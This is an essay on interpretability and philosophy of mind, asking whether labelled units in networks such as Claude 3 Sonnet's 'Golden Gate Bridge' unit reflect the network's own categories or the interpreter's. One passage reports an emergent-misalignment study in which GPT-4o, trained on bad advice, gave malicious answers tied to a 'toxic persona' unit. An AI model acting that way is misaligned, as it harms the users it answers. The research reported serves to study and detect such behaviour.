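# Whether Neural Network Features Are Already Categories Before Anyone Labels Them

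## Features, labels and the question

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. A training procedure, rather than an engineer, sets the weights by adjusting them gradually until the network does well on many examples. The finished network may translate, write code or recognise dogs, but nobody can tell from the weights how it does so. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out by looking inside trained networks for parts with a recognisable function. Researchers give these parts names such as "Golden Gate Bridge" or "code error", and call the named parts features.

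A name like "bridge feature" suggests that the network had already separated texts about bridges from everything else before anyone looked. That may be true. But the feature might instead vary smoothly or have no natural boundaries, and the person who named it might have added them.

### How one unit got its name

The best-known case is Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024). It used a second network, with only two layers, to break the internal states of Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's mid-sized commercial language model, into about 34 million components. Each component has a serial number and, for any given piece of text, a strength, which is nearly always zero. To learn what number 31,164,353 did, the researchers read the passages on which it fired most strongly. The examples they print all mention the Golden Gate Bridge, and they named the component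 after it. A neutral word for such a component is *unit*, which means anything inside a network that gets a name.

They then tested whether the name fit. The unit also fired strongly on the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in several languages, and on pictures of the bridge, although the second network had learned only from text. When they set the unit's strength to ten times its highest recorded value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, a notice for the general public, calls the unit a specific combination of neurons and counts it among millions of "concepts" in the model's "mind".

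Templeton and colleagues report that the unit fires more weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and assorted monuments. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an online critique, argues that the typical text on which the unit fires is irrelevant to the bridge by Anthropic's own scoring. It estimates by eye, from the published graph, that the name fits fewer than a tenth of the firings, and compares the name to calling water "the drowning liquid". Templeton and colleagues had already written that the largest firings have the most effect on what the model does, and that they expect very weak ones to mean little. If every firing counts equally, most have nothing to do with the bridge. Firings related to the bridge might well dominate a count weighted by effect on the output, but neither count settles what the name describes.

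### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes it through a stack of layers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains for lay readers that there are only long lists of numbers between the words that go in and the words that come out. The list that a layer produces for a given input is called an activation. Two numbers mark a point on a sheet of paper, and an activation of several thousand numbers marks a point in a space with that many dimensions. Nobody can picture such a space, but the same arithmetic works there.

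A neuron is one position in the list. The simplest hope for interpretability was that each neuron would stand for one thing, and some do, such as the neurons that vision networks reliably develop to respond to curves. Others, which researchers call polysemantic, respond to things with no evident connection. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher's essay on the field's vocabulary, quotes an earlier description of a neuron that responds to cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and the shiny fronts of cars.

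This led them to look at directions instead. A direction specifies fixed proportions in which to change many neurons at once, such as two parts up on one neuron and one part down on another. To measure how far an activation lies along a direction, one multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. The classic example uses the lists that a network assigns to single words. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a result close to "queen", as if one direction carried gender. In some layers, individual neurons have no special status anyway. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that one could scramble all the coordinates of such a layer and build the unscrambling into the next set of weights without changing the model's behavior. The layer containing the bridge unit is, to a first approximation, of this kind.

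The linear representation hypothesis generalises the idea. It holds that an activation is a sum of directions, each standing for one property of the input and each multiplied by the strength of that property:

activation = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

Here the W's are directions and the x's are strengths. Elhage and colleagues note that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the properties to be. The hypothesis specifies how properties combine, but not what the properties are. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) find good support for the weak claim that some properties have directions of their own, but substantial evidence against the strong claim that all do.

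### Three properties in two dimensions

A network can represent more properties than it has dimensions if their directions overlap. This is called superposition, and an invented example with very small numbers can show how it works.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three properties of a text, namely whether it is about bridges, whether it is in French and whether it contains code. Each property has its own direction, and the three directions are spaced evenly around a circle: (1, 0) for bridges, (−0.5, 0.87) for French and (−0.5, −0.87) for code. The table shows the activation for several texts and the reading along each direction.

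| Text | Activation | Bridge reading | French reading | Code reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges only | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| French only | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Bridges, in French | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one property is present, its reading is 1 and the other two are negative. Many layers turn negative numbers into zero, which removes this error. With two properties present, each reads at half strength. With all three, the directions cancel and the activation is the same as for a text with none of them. So the scheme works only if the properties seldom occur together. The first neuron has the value 1 for bridges and −0.5 for both French and code, so it seems to mix unrelated properties, even though each property has its own direction.

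Elhage and colleagues found that small networks learn arrangements like this on their own. They trained a network to represent five properties of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the properties were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each property was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs, with the properties in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, in a pentagon. Larger spaces have far more room, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

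It is less certain whether large language models work this way. Barez and colleagues still treat superposition in these models as a hypothesis, and note that polysemantic neurons can appear even when a network has enough neurons for every property.

### Sparse autoencoders, probes and steering

If activations are sums of directions, one would like to recover the directions. The tool that found the bridge unit, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), is a two-layer network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list, its dictionary. First it computes a strength for every entry in the dictionary, with negative values set to zero. Then it multiplies each direction by its strength and adds them up. Training penalises two things:

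loss = (distance between original and rebuilt activation)² + λ × (sum of the strengths)

The strengths here take the length of each direction into account, so the SAE cannot lower the second penalty by pairing small strengths with long directions. The number λ sets the weight of this penalty, which keeps most entries at zero. In the experiments of Templeton and colleagues, fewer than 300 entries were active on an average token, and the rebuilt activations explained at least 65 per cent of the variation in the originals. About 65 per cent of the entries in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

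As a side effect, the second penalty can favour a separate entry for a combination of features. In the invented example, a dictionary with the three original directions needs two entries at strength 1, a total of 2, to rebuild the activation for a French text about bridges. A dictionary with a fourth entry pointing at (0.5, 0.87) needs only that entry, at strength 1. If such texts are common enough, training will favour an entry for "bridges in French", whether or not the network ever treats that combination as a single thing.

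To build a probe, the researcher instead chooses a property beforehand, gathers examples with and without it, and trains a simple classifier to tell them apart from the network's activations. Linguists and computer scientists have used probes to look for parts of speech, sentence structure and gender. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the property. But the researcher chose how to divide the inputs, so the probe's success is poor evidence that the network divides them in the same place, or uses the information at all.

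Steering tests whether a model uses a direction in its activations. The researcher changes an activation along that direction and observes how the output changes. Templeton and colleagues did this with a unit they call "code error". When they turned it up while the model read correct code, the model produced an error message. When they turned it far down on faulty code, the model predicted the result that the code would have given without the fault. This is much better evidence that the unit has something to do with errors than a list of examples would be. It is little help in determining where errors stop and other things begin, because the experiment pushes the unit to extremes.

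### What counts as a feature

Elhage and colleagues found the word "feature" hard to define and weighed three candidates.

The broadest definition counts any function of the input as a feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* objects that this is far too broad. "Cat" and "car" seem to be features in a way that "cat plus car" does not, but the definition counts all three.

Another possible definition is that a feature is the presence of a concept people can understand. One objection is that a network might detect something nobody yet understands. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, could have found a chemical structure that chemists have no concept of. A more serious problem for this report is that the definition settles the question without any examination of a network. If a feature is by definition a human concept, then every feature matches a human category. A unit that fits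 no concept, or fits one only roughly, can't be a counterexample because the definition doesn't count it as a feature.

"Toy Models of Superposition" tentatively favors defining a feature as a property of the input to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. Under this definition, what counts as a feature at least depends on the networks. The paper admits that the definition is slightly circular. One can see why, since someone still has to say which property the larger network's neuron represents.

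The understandable-concept definition has nonetheless stayed in use. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines features as directions that correspond to interpretable concepts. Barez and colleagues are more careful. They allow for concepts that have no natural human description, but reserve "feature" for representations of concepts that humans can interpret. They define a concept broadly, as a "distinct, reusable unit of information", but still assume that the information comes in distinct pieces, which is part of what needs to be shown.

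### Vehicle and content

Some of the confusion arises simply because interpretability researchers use "feature" both for something in the network, such as a direction, and for something in the world, such as a bridge. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) separates the two with a distinction from the philosophy of mind. The vehicle of a representation is the internal item that does the representing, and the content is what it represents. In the Anthropic case, the vehicle is entry 31,164,353 of a dictionary, and the content, if the name is right, is the Golden Gate Bridge. Strictly speaking, a feature is then a unit with a single content, so calling a unit a feature already implies that it has only one.

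Researchers also disagree about vehicles. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) reports that the word "feature" is used for single neurons, directions and nodes in a circuit (a subnetwork that carries out some task), and attributes this to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. But agreeing on the vehicles would not settle what they represent. The word "bald" has an exact spelling even though baldness has no sharp boundary. Similarly, an SAE can produce a numbered entry with an exact direction even though what the entry represents has no sharp boundary. The content also need not be a category. Williams and colleagues take up the philosopher David Chalmers's point that a network might represent whole facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and a fact is not a class with members.

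### Training labels and interpreters' labels

"Label" also has two meanings. A training label is the correct answer attached to an example in the training data, such as "dog" for a photograph of a dog. The training procedure uses it to adjust the network's weights. An interpreter's label is the name that a person or another model gives to a unit after training, and it changes nothing in the network. It is best to use "label" alone only for the second kind.

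The label "code error" shows that a label can change while the unit stays the same. Templeton and colleagues first saw the unit fire on a Python variable misspelled "rihgt". It also fired on similar mistakes in two other programming languages but not on typing errors in English prose, which ruled out "typo". Then it fired on division by zero, which ruled out "typo in code", so the label became broader. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) started from behaviour. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on bad advice until it gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, then searched 2.1 million SAE units for ones that had become more active and could switch this behaviour on and off. The strongest of these fired on quotations from morally dubious characters, and they labelled it "toxic persona".

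Neither model's training data had labels for personas or code errors. When a language model learns from ordinary text, the correct answer for each example is the next token. Structure can form without labels for it. Barez and colleagues recount how early studies of text-predicting networks found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length. Still, the text itself reflects how people sort things. People had used the words "Golden Gate Bridge" for the same object thousands of times, long before any network was trained on them.

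### Where a category could come from

A category here is a class whose members are treated as alike and as distinct from everything else. If a unit's label names a category, that category could have come from the network, from its data and training objective, or from the interpreter. It can easily come from both of the first two. A network that has to predict the next word does better if it responds to all mentions of the bridge in the same way, and a class that began in the texts becomes the network's own once later layers respond alike to its members. If the interpreter is the only source, the label reflects a choice about which examples to read and where to stop reading. There may also be no category to trace, if what the network has is "pre-categorical" in one of the term's several senses.

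The bridge unit's faint firings are hard to interpret. Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations, all consistent with the same list of strongest examples, and do not choose between them. The strength of the firing might reflect how confident the model is that the bridge has come up, in which case a sharp category could lie behind a graded signal. Or the unit might fire fully for central cases and weakly for related ones, in which case the content itself is graded. The SAE may have failed to separate things that the model keeps separate. Overlapping directions may interfere with one another, as in the two-dimensional example. Or the label may be slightly wrong.

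Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes using labelled units to select training transcripts for safety review, and Wang and colleagues suggest building an early-warning system on units like "toxic persona". If a label fits only a unit's strongest firings, a low alarm threshold will produce many false alarms and a high one will miss real cases, as *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues about "code error".

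## What "pre-categorical" and "conceptual" can mean

Calling a network's representation pre-categorical can mean any of four things. A representation is *graded* if it varies continuously, with no jump where one category ends and another begins. It is *nonconceptual* if the network represents something without having the concepts needed to describe what it represents. It is *undivided* if no single way of dividing it into units is best, so that two tools may divide it differently and equally well. And a unit's content is *indeterminate* if no fact settles which of several things the unit represents.

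### One claim without the others

Two examples show that these claims are independent. A nurse moves a slider to show how warm she judges a bath to be. Her judgement is graded, but it is conceptual because she has the concept of warmth and any other concept needed to describe it. A car's oil-pressure light sorts every possible pressure into one of two classes, so its state is categorical, but it is nonconceptual because the car has no concept of oil or pressure.

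Suppose a bridge player remembers which suit is trumps. There are four possibilities and nothing in between. Her memory could be described as a colour (red or black) plus a shape (pointed or rounded), or as a colour plus a rank, because bridge counts hearts and spades as major suits and the other two as minor. Any two of these three properties determine the suit, and therefore the third property. If her brain doesn't happen to store two of them separately, there is no more reason to call one pair the parts of the memory than another. The memory is then undivided, even though the suits are sharply distinct, she has all the concepts, and nobody doubts which suit she means.

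An example of indeterminacy would be a network trained on photographs in which every dog wears a collar and nothing else does, with one neuron that fires fully for each dog and is otherwise silent. "Dog" and "collar" describe the neuron's activity equally well. Showing the network a dog without a collar would reveal whether the neuron fires, but not whether firing would be a mistake. Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, would settle that.

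Each of these claims raises a different problem for labels. If the content is graded, a label with a sharp boundary adds a boundary that the content lacks. (If a unit's strength only tracks the network's confidence, the vehicle is graded but the content need not be.) If the representation is undivided, the label may fit a unit that an equally good tool would not have found. If the content is indeterminate, the label picks one of several candidates. If the state is nonconceptual, the label's boundary may still be accurate, but the network may not represent the class in the way the label's words suggest.

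### The conceptual constraint

Philosophers developed the nonconceptual sense to describe perception in people and animals. A person's belief that their car is in the driveway is true because of how particles are arranged, but describing the belief in those terms would be wrong because the person may know no physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* states the general rule, called the conceptual constraint, that a description of what someone thinks or says may use only concepts that the person has.

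The rule rests on two ideas. The first is that the description should be faithful to how the person takes the world to be, and the second is that how a person takes the world to be depends on their concepts. Defenders of nonconceptual content accept the first idea but reject the second, because they hold that people can represent the world in ways their concepts do not limit. Rejecting the first idea too would make the issue trivial. For instance, some theories identify what someone believes with a function on possible worlds. Hardly anyone outside philosophy has the concept of such a function, so all content would count as nonconceptual.

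Cognitive scientists routinely break the constraint. David Marr's theory of vision describes early visual states in terms of zero-crossings, which are mathematical markers of sudden changes in brightness, though ordinary viewers have no concept of a zero-crossing. Linguists credit speakers with tacit knowledge of rules that most speakers could not understand if they read them. The philosopher John McDowell replies that states like these have content only in an "as if" sense.

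The label "code error" raises the same problem. If the constraint applies to networks, giving a unit that label implies that Claude 3 Sonnet has the concept of an error. If it does not, the label can be a correct description in the interpreter's own terms, as "zero-crossing" is, even if the network lacks that concept.

### Fineness of grain and "that shade"

Gareth Evans introduced the notion of nonconceptual content into analytic philosophy in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). He argued that the senses, including the sense of one's own body, supply information that is not yet conceptual. He also argued that this information becomes conscious only when it reaches a system that thinks and applies concepts. Later writers mostly dropped this requirement for consciousness and applied the notion of nonconceptual content to conscious experience.

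Christopher Peacocke made the best-known case for nonconceptual content in perception. People can see far more colours than they have names for, and tell apart far more shapes than they have concepts of. The belief that the grass is green has a single content, but many different experiences could lead to it. Peacocke also pointed out that a person sees a cup at a definite distance, but not in inches or centimetres.

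Peacocke proposed a method for specifying what such an experience represents. The theorist fixes an origin and axes in the perceiver's body, then states, for each point that the perceiver can just distinguish, whether a surface is there and, if so, its orientation, solidity, hue, brightness and saturation. The content of the experience is the set of all the ways of filling the surrounding space that match this description, and the experience is accurate if the actual space is filled in one of these ways. The perceiver can have the experience without the concepts, such as hue and saturation, that the theorist uses to describe it.

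McDowell answers the argument from fineness of grain by saying that people do have concepts this fine. Someone who looks at a particular green and thinks "that shade" has a concept of exactly that green, even without a name for it. On this view, someone who sees the lawn and comes to believe that it is green moves from a more specific conceptual content to a less specific one.

One difficulty with McDowell's reply is that concepts ought to be reusable, but people can often distinguish two shades side by side that they could not recognise a minute later. Another is that "that shade" seems to get its meaning from the experience. If so, the experience must already present the shade, and the concept cannot explain how it does. Still, McDowell's reply shows that fine detail alone does not prove that content is nonconceptual. Similarly, an activation of several thousand numbers is far more detailed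 than any label, but this does not show that the network lacks equally fine concepts.

Much as someone might say "that shade", an interpreter can point to the passages on which a unit fires and say "whatever these have in common". That may pick out the right content, but the interpreter is doing the pointing, not the network.

### The myth of the given

McDowell insists on concepts mainly because experience can justify beliefs. Seeing that the grass is green gives a person a reason to believe it, and McDowell holds that only something conceptual can be a reason. His argument derives from Wilfrid Sellars, who attacked the "myth of the given" in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956). The given is supposed to be something in experience that can justify beliefs even though having it requires no learning, concepts or other knowledge.

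Sellars argued that empiricists of the time wanted to hold three claims that cannot all be true:

- Whoever senses something red thereby knows that it is red.
- Nobody has to learn how to sense.
- People do have to learn how to know that something is red, because that takes the concept of red.

If sensing something red amounts to knowing that it is red, and sensing requires no learning, then that knowledge requires no learning either, and the third claim is false. Sellars gave up the first claim. He held that a sensation can cause a belief but does not amount to knowledge, and that only what already has a conceptual form can serve as evidence.

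According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of nonconceptual content can reply that such content may still support a belief by being consistent with it or making it more probable.

Sellars accepted that people have nonconceptual sensations and denied only that these could justify beliefs by themselves. His argument therefore doesn't show that nothing in a network comes before concepts, and it has no bearing on whether an activation is graded or divided. It would apply to a network's internal states only if someone claimed that the network knows things on the basis of those states.

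It applies more directly to the people reading the network. When someone looks through the examples that activate a unit most strongly and reports "Golden Gate Bridge", the report depends on concepts they learned elsewhere and on assumptions, such as that the strongest activations matter most. It therefore needs defending like any other claim, even though the reader may feel that the content was there to see. The report may still be true, because a reader can need concepts to recognise a category without having invented it.

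### Nonconceptual states and nonconceptual contents

"Nonconceptual" can describe either a mental state or its content, a distinction the philosopher Riki Heck drew in 2000. On the state view, a perception is nonconceptual because a creature can have it without having the relevant concepts, but it may have the same content as a belief. On the content view, perceptions and beliefs have different kinds of content.

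This distinction affects how accurate a label can be. If the "code error" unit is nonconceptual only in the state sense, it may represent exactly what a programmer believes on noticing a bug, and the label can be exactly right even though the network has no concept of an error. If the content itself is nonconceptual, a label made of words can describe it, as Peacocke's description does for experience, but cannot have the same content. So showing that a network lacks the concept "error" is not enough to show that the label is wrong.

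Whether a network has a concept also depends on what having one requires. On the least demanding view, having the concept of a dog, for example, requires only the ability to tell dogs from other things. A stricter view also requires the thinker to appreciate the grounds for judging that something is a dog. The strictest requires the thinker to be able to defend that judgement. A network that reliably recognises dogs has the concept on the first view, but may well lack it on the third.

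### Dretske's digital and analogue

A state can carry information about a category without sorting anything into it. *Sensation and Perception* (Dretske, 1981) draws this distinction with the words "digital" and "analogue", used in an unusual sense.

A signal can carry a fact, such as the fact that an object *s* is F, in digital or analogue form. The form is digital exactly when the signal conveys nothing else about *s* except what is nested in *s*'s being F, meaning whatever follows from it. For example, a thing's being a rectangle is nested in its being a square. The form is analogue if the signal also conveys something more specific about *s*. The sentence "The cup has coffee in it" carries that information in digital form. A photograph of the cup carries it in analogue form, because the photograph also shows roughly how much coffee there is and what the cup looks like.

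Dretske's worked example is a device that signals to learner drivers when to change gear. A speedometer registers one of 100 equally likely speeds, from 0 to 99 miles per hour, and passes its reading to a converter that plays one of four tones. Each bit of information halves the number of possibilities, so a tone that covers *n* of the 100 speeds carries log₂(100/*n*) bits.

| Speed (mph) | Tone | Speeds covered | Bits carried |
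|---|---|---|---|
| 0–14 | lowest | 15 | 2.74 |
| 15–24 | second | 10 | 3.32 |
| 25–49 | third | 25 | 2.00 |
| 50–99 | highest | 50 | 1.00 |

At 43 mph the speedometer carries about 6.64 bits. It carries "43 mph" in digital form, because that is the most specific information it gives about the speed. It carries "between 25 and 49" in analogue form, because that information is contained in the more specific reading. The third tone carries "between 25 and 49" in digital form. On average a tone keeps only about 1.7 of the original bits, and that loss makes the device a classifier, which responds to 32 mph exactly as it does to 43. In Dretske's view, a system has to discard some information to classify anything.

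A signal can be analogue in this sense without being graded. The speedometer could click through 100 separate positions and still carry the range in analogue form. Classifying also doesn't require more information. A sharp-eyed child who doesn't know what a daffodil is may take in more about the flower than a short-sighted teacher who does. To learn the concept, the child has to change how she codes the information she already receives.

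This helps explain why a probe is weak evidence of a category. A probe for French may succeed because the activation contains the information that the text is French along with much else, as the speedometer reading contains the gear range. In Dretske's sense, the network has classified the text as French only if some later stage responds the same way to French texts despite their differences.

Dretske's definition of information is very strict, however. In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, Dretske (1983) holds that a signal carries the information that *s* is F only if the probability that *s* is F, given the signal, is 1. With a lower threshold, a signal could carry two pieces of information separately but fail to carry them together. The bridge unit also fires weakly for other landmarks, so by Dretske's standard its weak firings don't carry the information that a text mentions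 the bridge. Few units in a real network would meet this standard, so applying the distinction to real networks requires relaxing the definition.

### Below the level of concepts

Philosophers and psychologists argued about concepts in neural networks long before language models existed. In the 1980s, connectionists tried to model the mind with networks of simple elements, in opposition to an older tradition that modelled it as a program working on symbols. Smolensky's *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988) gave the best-known account of what the elements mean.

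Smolensky held that concepts are complex patterns of activity over many neurons, and that each neuron takes part in many such patterns. He placed the neurons at a *subconceptual* level and rejected the idea that each one stands for something like a word. He also held that a complete, formal and precise description of how the system works is generally possible only at this level, not in terms of concepts.

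The first part of this fits the bridge unit rather well, since the unit is a direction across many neurons. The second part is a warning that a list of labelled units could be useful and largely correct but still not fully describe what the network does.

One of Smolensky's examples is a model by David Rumelhart and James McClelland that puts English verbs into the past tense. People describe this task with words such as "go" and "went", but the model used many fine-grained features of sound, such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". Rumelhart and McClelland had adapted these features from existing linguistic theory, so they were still categories supplied by researchers, even though they were smaller than words.

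Some neurons may not represent anything. Shea, in *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content*, describes a colour-classifying network whose input consists of 12 light readings, each written as eight binary digits. Each of these 96 digits correlates with many facts about the colour, but it has a meaning only as part of an eight-digit number. Shea argues that the same often holds for neurons deeper in a network, and that training can build representations out of parts that merely carry information. The middle layer of NETtalk, a 1980s network that learned to pronounce written English, had no relevant groupings at first, but after training its activations fell into separate regions for vowels and consonants. The training labels specified individual sounds, and the network formed the broader division while learning to produce them.

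In *The connectionist construction of concepts*, Cussins (1990) argued that classical cognitive science explains the mind by relations among concepts, and that this kind of explanation does not suit Smolensky's networks. Cussins wanted to explain how concepts could be built from nonconceptual content.

But a theorist needs a way to specify a content without using the concepts that the account is meant to explain. *Content, Embodiment and Objectivity* (Cussins, 1992), which develops a somewhat different theory, takes one from Evans. We can describe what a person grasps in thinking about a coffee mug by referring to the person's abilities to reach for the mug, follow it as it moves, and respond when it changes. The thought is still about the mug, and its truth depends on the mug, but the abilities specify how the mug figures in the person's experience. Applied to a network, this would mean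 describing a unit by what it enables the network to do, and leaving open whether any single word covers that.

### A network that learned places

In "Connectionism, Cognitive Maps and the Development of Objectivity" (1993), Ron Chrisley tried to observe such a construction. Chrisley and Holland's *Connectionist Synthetic Epistemology* (1994) describes the network and a nearly identical set-up.

A simulated agent moves around a grid of 81 cells. Each cell gives it one of 16 possible sensations, so many cells feel the same. After a journey that starts and ends at home, the network goes back over the route and learns to predict each sensation. It takes a five-number code for a location and a move, computes a code for the next location, and uses that code to predict the sensation there. It then uses the new code for the next move. Nobody specifies which code should stand for which cell.

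At first the network typically used different codes for the same cell, depending on how the agent had reached it. It represented something about its surroundings, but hardly a place that stays the same however the agent arrives. In many cases it later developed codes that worked alike for both approaches to a cell where the route crossed itself. It could then apply what it had learned about leaving that cell after one approach to the other, and correctly predict the outcome of a path it had never taken.

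Chrisley treated this as a step towards a more objective way of representing space, and towards concepts. Such objectivity comes in degrees. The codes for a cell were similar but not identical, and Chrisley and Holland doubted that such a network could ever become fully systematic. The network was also tiny, and its world was already divided into cells. Still, the example shows how a label can be premature. Labelling an early code with the coordinates of its cell would have correctly identified where the agent was, but wrongly implied that the network could already recognise that cell when the agent reached it by another route.

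### Systematicity and the generality constraint

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn were unimpressed by the subconceptual level. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, their 1988 reply to the connectionists, they remarked that symbolic theorists had always analysed words, sounds and images into smaller features. Both sides could include subconceptual features in their theories, but they disagreed about whether mental representations have parts that can be rearranged, as the words of a sentence can.

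Fodor and Pylyshyn argue for such parts by observing that English speakers who understand "John loves the girl" also understand "the girl loves John". Someone memorising a phrase book, by contrast, could learn either sentence without the other. Thought shows the same pattern as language does, and they call this pattern systematicity. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. The obvious explanation is that both thoughts have the same parts in a different order. Connectionist models, as Fodor and Pylyshyn understood them, had no such parts and so left the pattern unexplained. They accepted that a network could run a system of symbols, but believed connectionism would then tell us little about thinking itself.

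The argument is about human minds, so we can't assume it applies to trained networks. We would have to test whether a given network shows this pattern. If it does, the network could be using reusable parts, or it could have learned from so many examples that the pattern appears without them.

Evans had already proposed a similar requirement, the generality constraint, under which a thinker must be able to recombine a concept with any other concept of the right kind. Someone who can think that Anna is tall, and who has the concepts of Ben and of being tired, must also be able to think that Ben is tall and that Anna is tired. Fodor and Pylyshyn offer systematicity as a fact that a theory has to explain, whereas Evans makes generality a condition for having a concept at all.

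A state with no separable parts fails this test. Shea calls such a state a "non-conceptual representation" if it can be correct or incorrect. For example, an animal might have an alarm state that is correct only when there is a snake on the ground, though no part of the state stands for the snake or for the ground. An animal with only this state can't use it to represent a snake in a tree. The alarm can therefore divide situations sharply without involving a concept of a snake.

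To apply the constraint to a network, a researcher would test whether a representation learned in some combinations also works in others. A clear failure would count against calling the representation a concept. Success is harder to assess, because nobody can test every combination and the supposedly new ones may have appeared in the training data.

### Early tests on networks

In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022), Charles Lovering and Ellie Pavlick turned criteria of this kind into experiments. They took their criteria from a later book by Fodor rather than from Evans, but two of their four tests concern reuse and recombination. They made images in 18 classes with nonsense names such as "dax". Each class combined one of three layouts, one of three shapes, and a clean or fuzzy outline. They ran the tests on five vision networks, three of which had already been trained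 on large collections of other images.

They first tested whether the networks' answers depended on the right visual properties, using pairs of images that differed in only one of these properties. The networks were right about 98 per cent of the time. When nearly every training image of a class had the same colour, and colour was misleading in the test, the three pretrained networks were still right about 75 per cent of the time. Guessing would be right 5.6 per cent of the time.

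The next test came closest to the generality constraint. Lovering and Pavlick trained probes to detect a property such as "vertical" in some classes, then tested them on classes where it appeared with other shapes and outlines. The probes reached about 75 per cent accuracy even when they had seen each property in only one class, and did better with more varied training. Lovering and Pavlick also tried to remove one property, such as layout, from the activations. Afterwards, probes could mostly no longer detect that property but could still detect the others.

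All five networks failed the last test. If a network recognises a "dax" partly by its layout, then removing the layout from its activations should make it confuse a "dax" with classes that differ from it only in layout. But the classifiers that named the classes still told these classes apart far better than chance. The probes had evidently found information that these classifiers did not depend on. Lovering and Pavlick suggest that the networks may represent each whole class as well as its parts, and use only the whole-class representation. Or the removal may have failed because it took out only one direction. Removing more directions damaged all the properties at once.

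It is hard to conclude from these results whether the networks have concepts. The combinations were lists of properties in which order makes no difference, so they have no equivalent of the difference between "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John". Lovering and Pavlick also built the images from separate categories, to give Fodor's theory the benefit of the doubt. There were only three layouts and nothing between them, so a network that divides layouts into kinds could pass the same tests as one that places them on a continuous scale.

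## Testing whether a representation is divided into categories

To test whether a network divides a continuous range into categories, a researcher has to vary the input in small steps and measure how the activations change at each step. Lovering and Pavlick's layouts do not vary in this way.

Suppose a network represents each of six shades of grey by a single number. A researcher calls shades 1 to 3 light and shades 4 to 6 dark. The table shows three ways the network could represent the shades.

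| Representation | Numbers for shades 1 to 6 | Accuracy of a light/dark probe | Step from shade 3 to 4, relative to the other steps | Spread within classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 100% | the same | 0.074 |
| Warped | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7, 8 | 100% | three times as long | 0.027 |
| Collapsed | 2, 2, 2, 7, 7, 7 | 100% | the only step | 0 |

The last column is the average variance within the two classes, divided by the squared distance between their averages.

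The probe separates light from dark perfectly in every row. In the even row, the researcher chose the only boundary, and a probe for "darker than shade 2" would work just as well. In the warped row, the network itself has a jump between shades 3 and 4, but it still distinguishes the shades within each side. In the collapsed row, the differences within each class are gone, and no later layer can recover them from these numbers. The claim that a network "represents the category" could describe any of the three, but only the collapsed network treats all members of a class alike, as Dretske required of a classifier.

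### Neural collapse

Networks trained to sort images can come very close to the collapsed row. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 networks of three standard designs on seven collections of images. They kept training after the networks classified practically every training image correctly, which is common practice because it makes the correct answers more confident. During this phase four things happened in the last layer before the output:

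- The activations for images of the same class converged on a single point, the class average.
- The class averages, measured from the overall average, became equally long and spread out at the widest equal angles possible.
- The weights that the output layer uses to recognise each class came to point in the same direction as that class's average.
- The network's answer became simply the class whose average was nearest.

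They called this neural collapse. For C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two averages approaches −1/(C − 1). The angle is 120 degrees for three classes, as in the earlier invented example with bridge, French and code directions, and about 96 degrees for ten. Because all the angles are equal, a fully collapsed network places cats no closer to dogs than to trucks.

These categories come from the training labels. The usual mathematical explanation of collapse treats the activations as numbers that training can set freely, without regard to the images, so it predicts collapse for any training labels, however arbitrary. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) tested how much the images matter by training networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with labels that did not match the images.

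In one experiment, researchers split each of ten classes in two at random, which gave 20 training labels. The network's activations first formed ten clusters, matching the real classes, and only later formed 20. The network therefore ended up dividing each class in a way that didn't correspond to any systematic difference between the photographs.

In another experiment, Yang and colleagues merged dissimilar classes in pairs, such as airplanes with dogs, and cats with ships. The activations collapsed into five clusters, as the theory predicts, but each cluster still consisted of two smaller ones, even after 1,000 passes through the training data. The researchers ran a clustering program that looked for two groups in each merged class, without telling it which images belonged together. A simple classifier trained on the resulting groups identified the ten original classes in new photographs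 with 93 per cent accuracy, about as well as the same kind of network trained with all ten labels.

A network can therefore look collapsed by the usual measures and still keep nearly all the information about what it was supposed to ignore. The output layer treats airplanes and dogs alike, even though the activations it receives still differ between them. Whether the network has discarded the difference depends on whether one examines the output layer or those activations.

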